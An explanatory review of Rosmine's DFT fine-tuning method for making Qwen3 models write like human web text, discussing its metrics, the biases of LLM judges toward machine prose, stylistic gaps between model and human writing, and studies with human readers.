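Rosmine trained instruction-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 185,000 documents from FineWeb, a collection of web pages. A larger Qwen3 model first removed lines that didn't belong to the main text, such as contact details, and then wrote a prompt for each document that the document could plausibly answer. For three quarters of the documents, the prompt also included an outline with the document's facts and quotations.

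Rosmine compared the models' texts with 2,000 human documents from outside the training data, using token-frequency distance, MMD on embeddings and a judge score. GPT-5.4-mini judged the texts for 400 of the prompts. The score is twice the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the generated text, so 1 means parity and 2 means it always preferred the generated text.

The baseline was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same data. Token distance was lowest at a temperature of 1, but the other two measures were best at lower temperatures. Rosmine therefore tried several learning rates, two ways of updating the parameters and many sampling settings, and took the best value of each measure separately. This "super baseline" is better than any single SFT model, whereas each DFT model had one fixed configuration.

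| Model | MMD | Judge score | Token distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, SFT | 0.047 | 0.27 | 0.0040 |
| 4 billion, DFT | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.0042 |
| 8 billion, SFT | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.0040 |
| 8 billion, DFT | 0.023 | 0.56 | 0.0031 |
| 14 billion, SFT | 0.037 | 0.49 | 0.0039 |
| 14 billion, DFT | 0.018 | 0.80 | 0.0036 |

At 14 billion parameters, the judge preferred the DFT text to the human text in 40% of comparisons, against 24.5% for the baseline. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points in 400 comparisons, so the improvement is real for this judge. The 14-billion-parameter DFT model scored only 0.73 in another evaluation, but chance could explain that difference. Token distance improved much less than the other two measures and got slightly worse at 4 billion parameters.

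More data of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap. The judge score of the 14-billion-parameter baseline was 0.475 after a quarter of the training data, 0.49 after half and 0.44 after all of it.

Rosmine also tried two existing methods for imitating human text. TextGAIL trains a language model against a discriminator. It beat SFT on outputs of 64 tokens but became unstable at 1,024, despite many modifications. IQ-Learn infers a reward that would explain the human examples. At a temperature of 0.9, it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's judge score from 0.09 to 0.25, but no single sampling setting beat the super baseline.

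### Faults that remained

DFT largely fixed the habit of starting three sentences in a row with the same word, but it left another obvious fault, which is that some texts contain non-English characters. The table gives the share of texts with each fault.

| Source of text | Non-English characters | Repeated sentence openings |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.1% | 17.4% |
| SFT, temperature 0.7 | 1.0% | 53.3% |
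| SFT, temperature 0.8 | 3.2% | 43.8% |
| SFT, temperature 0.9 | 9.1% | 29.9% |
| SFT, temperature 1.0 | 36.5% | 16.3% |
| DFT | 8.1% | 18.6% |

No SFT setting does nearly as well on both counts, but DFT still produces non-English characters about 80 times as often as people do. This fault has little effect on either distance, so a developer who tracked only those two measures could easily miss it, though a reader would spot it at once. Rare tokens hardly affect a Euclidean distance, and in one SFT model the ten largest contributors, all very common tokens, accounted for 87% of the squared distance. A stray character probably also has little effect on the embedding of a long text.

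DFT also lowered BLEU, which measures how many phrases a text shares with the human text, from 0.062 to 0.051 at 14 billion parameters and by similar amounts in the smaller models. Rosmine traced the baseline's higher score to a setting that samples from only the two most likely tokens, which leads to stock phrases. "Be used to" occurred 621 times in the baseline's texts and 55 times in DFT's. Rosmine concluded that BLEU gives higher scores to text with overused phrases, and disregarded it.

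This explanation is plausible, since two good essays on the same subject may share few phrases. But Rosmine rejected the measure after seeing the result and didn't report how often the human texts use these phrases, so the counts don't show which model is closer to human writing. Self-BLEU, which measures overlap between a model's own outputs, gives better support. It was 0.063 for DFT, 0.061 for human text and 0.079 for SFT at a temperature of 0.9.

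Other researchers can't reproduce the experiment because Rosmine has not published the algorithm, but anyone can try the 14-billion-parameter model in a public demo. Rosmine also offers to train other people's models with DFT as a service, and so has a commercial interest in the results.

### Why the judge preferred less human text

Rosmine ran the same measures on four leading models of the time.

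| Model | MMD | Judge score | Token distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFT, 14 billion | 0.018 | 0.73 | 0.0039 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.11 | 1.96 | 0.035 |
| Claude 4.6 | 0.16 | 1.88 | 0.023 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 0.16 | 1.84 | 0.031 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.025 |

The four models' MMD was six to nine times DFT's, yet the judge preferred their texts to the human ones in 92% to 98% of comparisons. DFT's judge score is the best if the aim is to match human text, because it is closest to 1, and the worst if the aim is to maximise the score. The rise from 0.49 to 0.80 is an improvement under either aim, so we can't tell from it whether closeness to human text made the writing better.

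Rosmine warns against reading much into this comparison. The other models had different training data, which puts them at a disadvantage on MMD and token distance. Judge models tend to favour text by language models, which gives all four an advantage on the judge score. GPT 5.4, which got the highest score, also comes from the same family as the judge.

Even with an unbiased judge, matching human statistics would limit how good the text could get, because a model that already writes better than the average web page would have to get worse to match it.

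### Biases of model judges

Rosmine repeated the comparison of DFT and SFT with seven other judges from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All seven scored DFT higher, by 11% to 142%. DFT's advantage is therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of one judge, but the judges could share a bias.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models described products, scientific papers and films, and then chose between these descriptions and human ones. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions in 77% to 95% of cases, while people chose them in 36%. Żatuchin found no clear sign that models favour their own text over that of other models (the estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6). Using a different model as the judge is therefore unlikely to remove the bias towards model-written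 text.

In the same data, the order of the two texts decided a typical model's choice for about 40% of items. Randomising the order, as Rosmine did, stops this bias from favouring either side but pulls the score towards parity. A judge that strongly favours the first text can therefore make a model's text look closer to human writing than it is.

A shared preference for machine prose probably doesn't explain DFT's gain over SFT, since DFT made the text less like typical machine prose. But because of that preference, a score of 0.80 may overstate how close DFT comes to human quality. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that judge models preferred generated summaries to human ones, and more strongly when the two shared less wording. Such a judge could give text a lower score as it becomes more human.

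Human readers can disagree sharply with a judge model about the same texts. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected ratings of 100 human stories and 100 by five language models, without telling the raters who wrote them. On a five-point scale, people gave the human stories 3.16 for creativity and the generated ones 3.27, but the difference was not statistically significant. A judge model gave the human stories 4.90 and every generated story a 5. It also gave all the generated stories full marks for five other qualities, including originality.

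Simple statistics were no better guides to quality. Tutone and colleagues compared the human ratings with seven automatic measures, including perplexity, variety of words and repetition of sentence structures. Most correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. Readers slightly preferred more predictable stories, and the measures of variety tended to correlate weakly and negatively with their ratings. A developer who matched these statistics could therefore expect little change in readers' ratings.

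### How model prose differs from human prose

Chatbots have recognisable writing habits that people don't share. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models the first 500 words of thousands of texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and asked for 500 more in the same style. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "smiling at the crowd", 5.3 times as often as people did, and nouns formed from verbs and adjectives, such as "development", 2.1 times as often. The word "tapestry" was 155 times as common as in human text and appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's outputs.

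In the Llama 3 family, base models were much closer to human style than instruction-tuned ones, and larger models were not consistently closer than smaller ones. Reinhart and colleagues therefore suspect that instruction tuning causes most of the difference. This complicates Rosmine's argument against SFT. DFT and the SFT baseline both started from instruction-tuned models, so some of the faults in the SFT text may be left over from that earlier training. Rosmine tried starting from base models, but they followed the prompts poorly and scored worse.

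Ordinary fine-tuning can sometimes remove much of the difference between generated and human text. Reinhart's annotated bibliography *llm style* describes a 2025 study by Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko in which fine-tuning on tweets brought the grammar of generated tweets much closer to that of tweets written by people.

Newer models still have this problem. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, which compares model text with *New York Times* articles, reports that recent instruction-tuned models use less varied grammar and vocabulary than older models without that tuning. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with language models contained about half as many pronouns as people's own essays, and 33% more adjectives. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns.

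To judge whether a difference between model and human text matters, a developer needs to know how much human texts differ from one another. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) divides each stylistic difference between a model and people by the usual variation between consecutive passages of one human text. Rosmine made a similar comparison for word use. The token that DFT overused most, "file", was 5.7 times as common as in a human sample, but it was also 4.1 times as common in one human sample as in another. In GPT-5's text, "corridors" was 45 times as common as in human text. DFT therefore seems to avoid the worst overuse, although its token frequencies still differ measurably from those of human text.

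Models trained to sound human can also overshoot human statistics. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to rewrite generated text in a human style. The one based on Mistral-7B had the largest average shift across 11 stylistic markers, but only because it went past the human values on several of them.

### Style without substance

A model can match style closely and still get its facts wrong. In 2023, developers hoped to copy ChatGPT's abilities cheaply by fine-tuning small open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach with models of up to 13 billion parameters. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

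The imitation model's style was very close to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the untrained model also used a list 13% of the time, the imitation model 81%, and ChatGPT on a second try 83%. The correlation between the lengths of the model's answers and ChatGPT's was −0.11 for the untrained model and 0.62 for the imitation model, compared with 0.67 between two sets of ChatGPT answers.

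Yet the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Training the model instead on ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions raised its accuracy to 27%. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowd workers without expert knowledge or much time mistook a confident, well-organised style for correct content.

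These models are small and old by current standards, but Rosmine's evaluation has the same gap. None of its measures tests whether statements are true, and most of the prompts supplied the facts in an outline. A model that writes convincing prose from a good outline could still invent facts without one.

### Tests with human readers

Some readers slightly prefer the words that others complain about. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, built pairs of scientific abstracts with similar content and length. One abstract contained many of the words that a Llama model uses more after learning from human feedback, and the other contained few. Participants, most of them in Africa, chose the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of about 4,000 ratings. When that abstract contained "nuanced", which the tuned model used over 80 times as often as the base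 model, they chose it only 46.6% of the time.

Such small preferences can add up when developers train a model on many of them. A word that slightly improves one abstract may be tiresome by the hundredth abstract that uses it. Word frequencies can reveal this repetition, but pairwise ratings can't.

Machine editing can make individual texts clearer even as it makes them less like human writing. In a pilot for *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), 20 researchers compared paragraphs from scientific papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. They tended to find the polished versions clearer and more exciting, although these had a less varied vocabulary. They had no significant preference on trustworthiness. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reports that 45% of participants preferred research abstracts that a person had written and a model had edited. Purely human and purely generated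 abstracts each got 27% to 28%.

Tests of methods that make text sound less like AI often involve very few readers. The human evaluation in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) consisted of one author rating 60 pairs of texts.

The best evidence that closing the gap between generated and human text can improve writing comes from fiction and literary non-fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked graduates of leading American creative writing programmes to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. They gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same instructions. They then fine-tuned a separate ChatGPT model on the complete works of each of 30 of the 50.

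Readers compared human and generated excerpts without knowing which was which. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and higher values favour the generated text.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing graduates, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| Writing graduates, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |
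| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 |

After the models were fine-tuned, the writing graduates reversed their judgement of quality and chose the generated excerpt an estimated 58% of the time. An AI detector flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models but 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. The graduates judged the generated text to be much better when it lacked the usual signs of machine writing. General readers had preferred the generated text even when it was easy to detect, so they evidently didn't mind those signs much.

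The experiment doesn't show that the change in countable features caused the improvement. Among excerpts generated before fine-tuning, writing graduates gave lower ratings to those the detector scored as more machine-like. Stylistic measures, especially the density of clichés, explained only 16.4% of that effect. Chakrabarty and colleagues also used fine-tuning instead of matching chosen statistics, and training on a whole body of work can teach a model far more than how to avoid clichés.

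### Choosing which texts to match

Universal Prior's *On Slop*, an essay by a blogger who writes with AI, separates two complaints that people often combine: poor thinking, which also occurs in human writing, and a recognisable machine style. Matching word frequencies is a reasonable remedy for the machine style but does little for poor thinking, since a shallow argument can have ordinary word frequencies.

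The essay also shows why developers might prefer a fixed list of stylistic faults to a general judge. When the blogger had a model pick the best of five versions of a paragraph, the winner seemed worse than the original. The blogger then combined a mechanical count of stock expressions with several critics, each checking for one kind of fault in the reasoning. In a blind test on 40 paragraphs, the blogger liked the results about as often as human originals, though this is only one person's opinion of their own system.

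The choice of human texts probably matters at least as much as the method. Chakrabarty and colleagues trained on books by acclaimed authors, so output that resembled the training texts resembled good writing. Rosmine trained on web pages, so even a perfect match would be only as good as those pages. Using DFT on better texts might produce better prose, but so far Rosmine has reported results only for web documents and hasn't reported any ratings by human readers.
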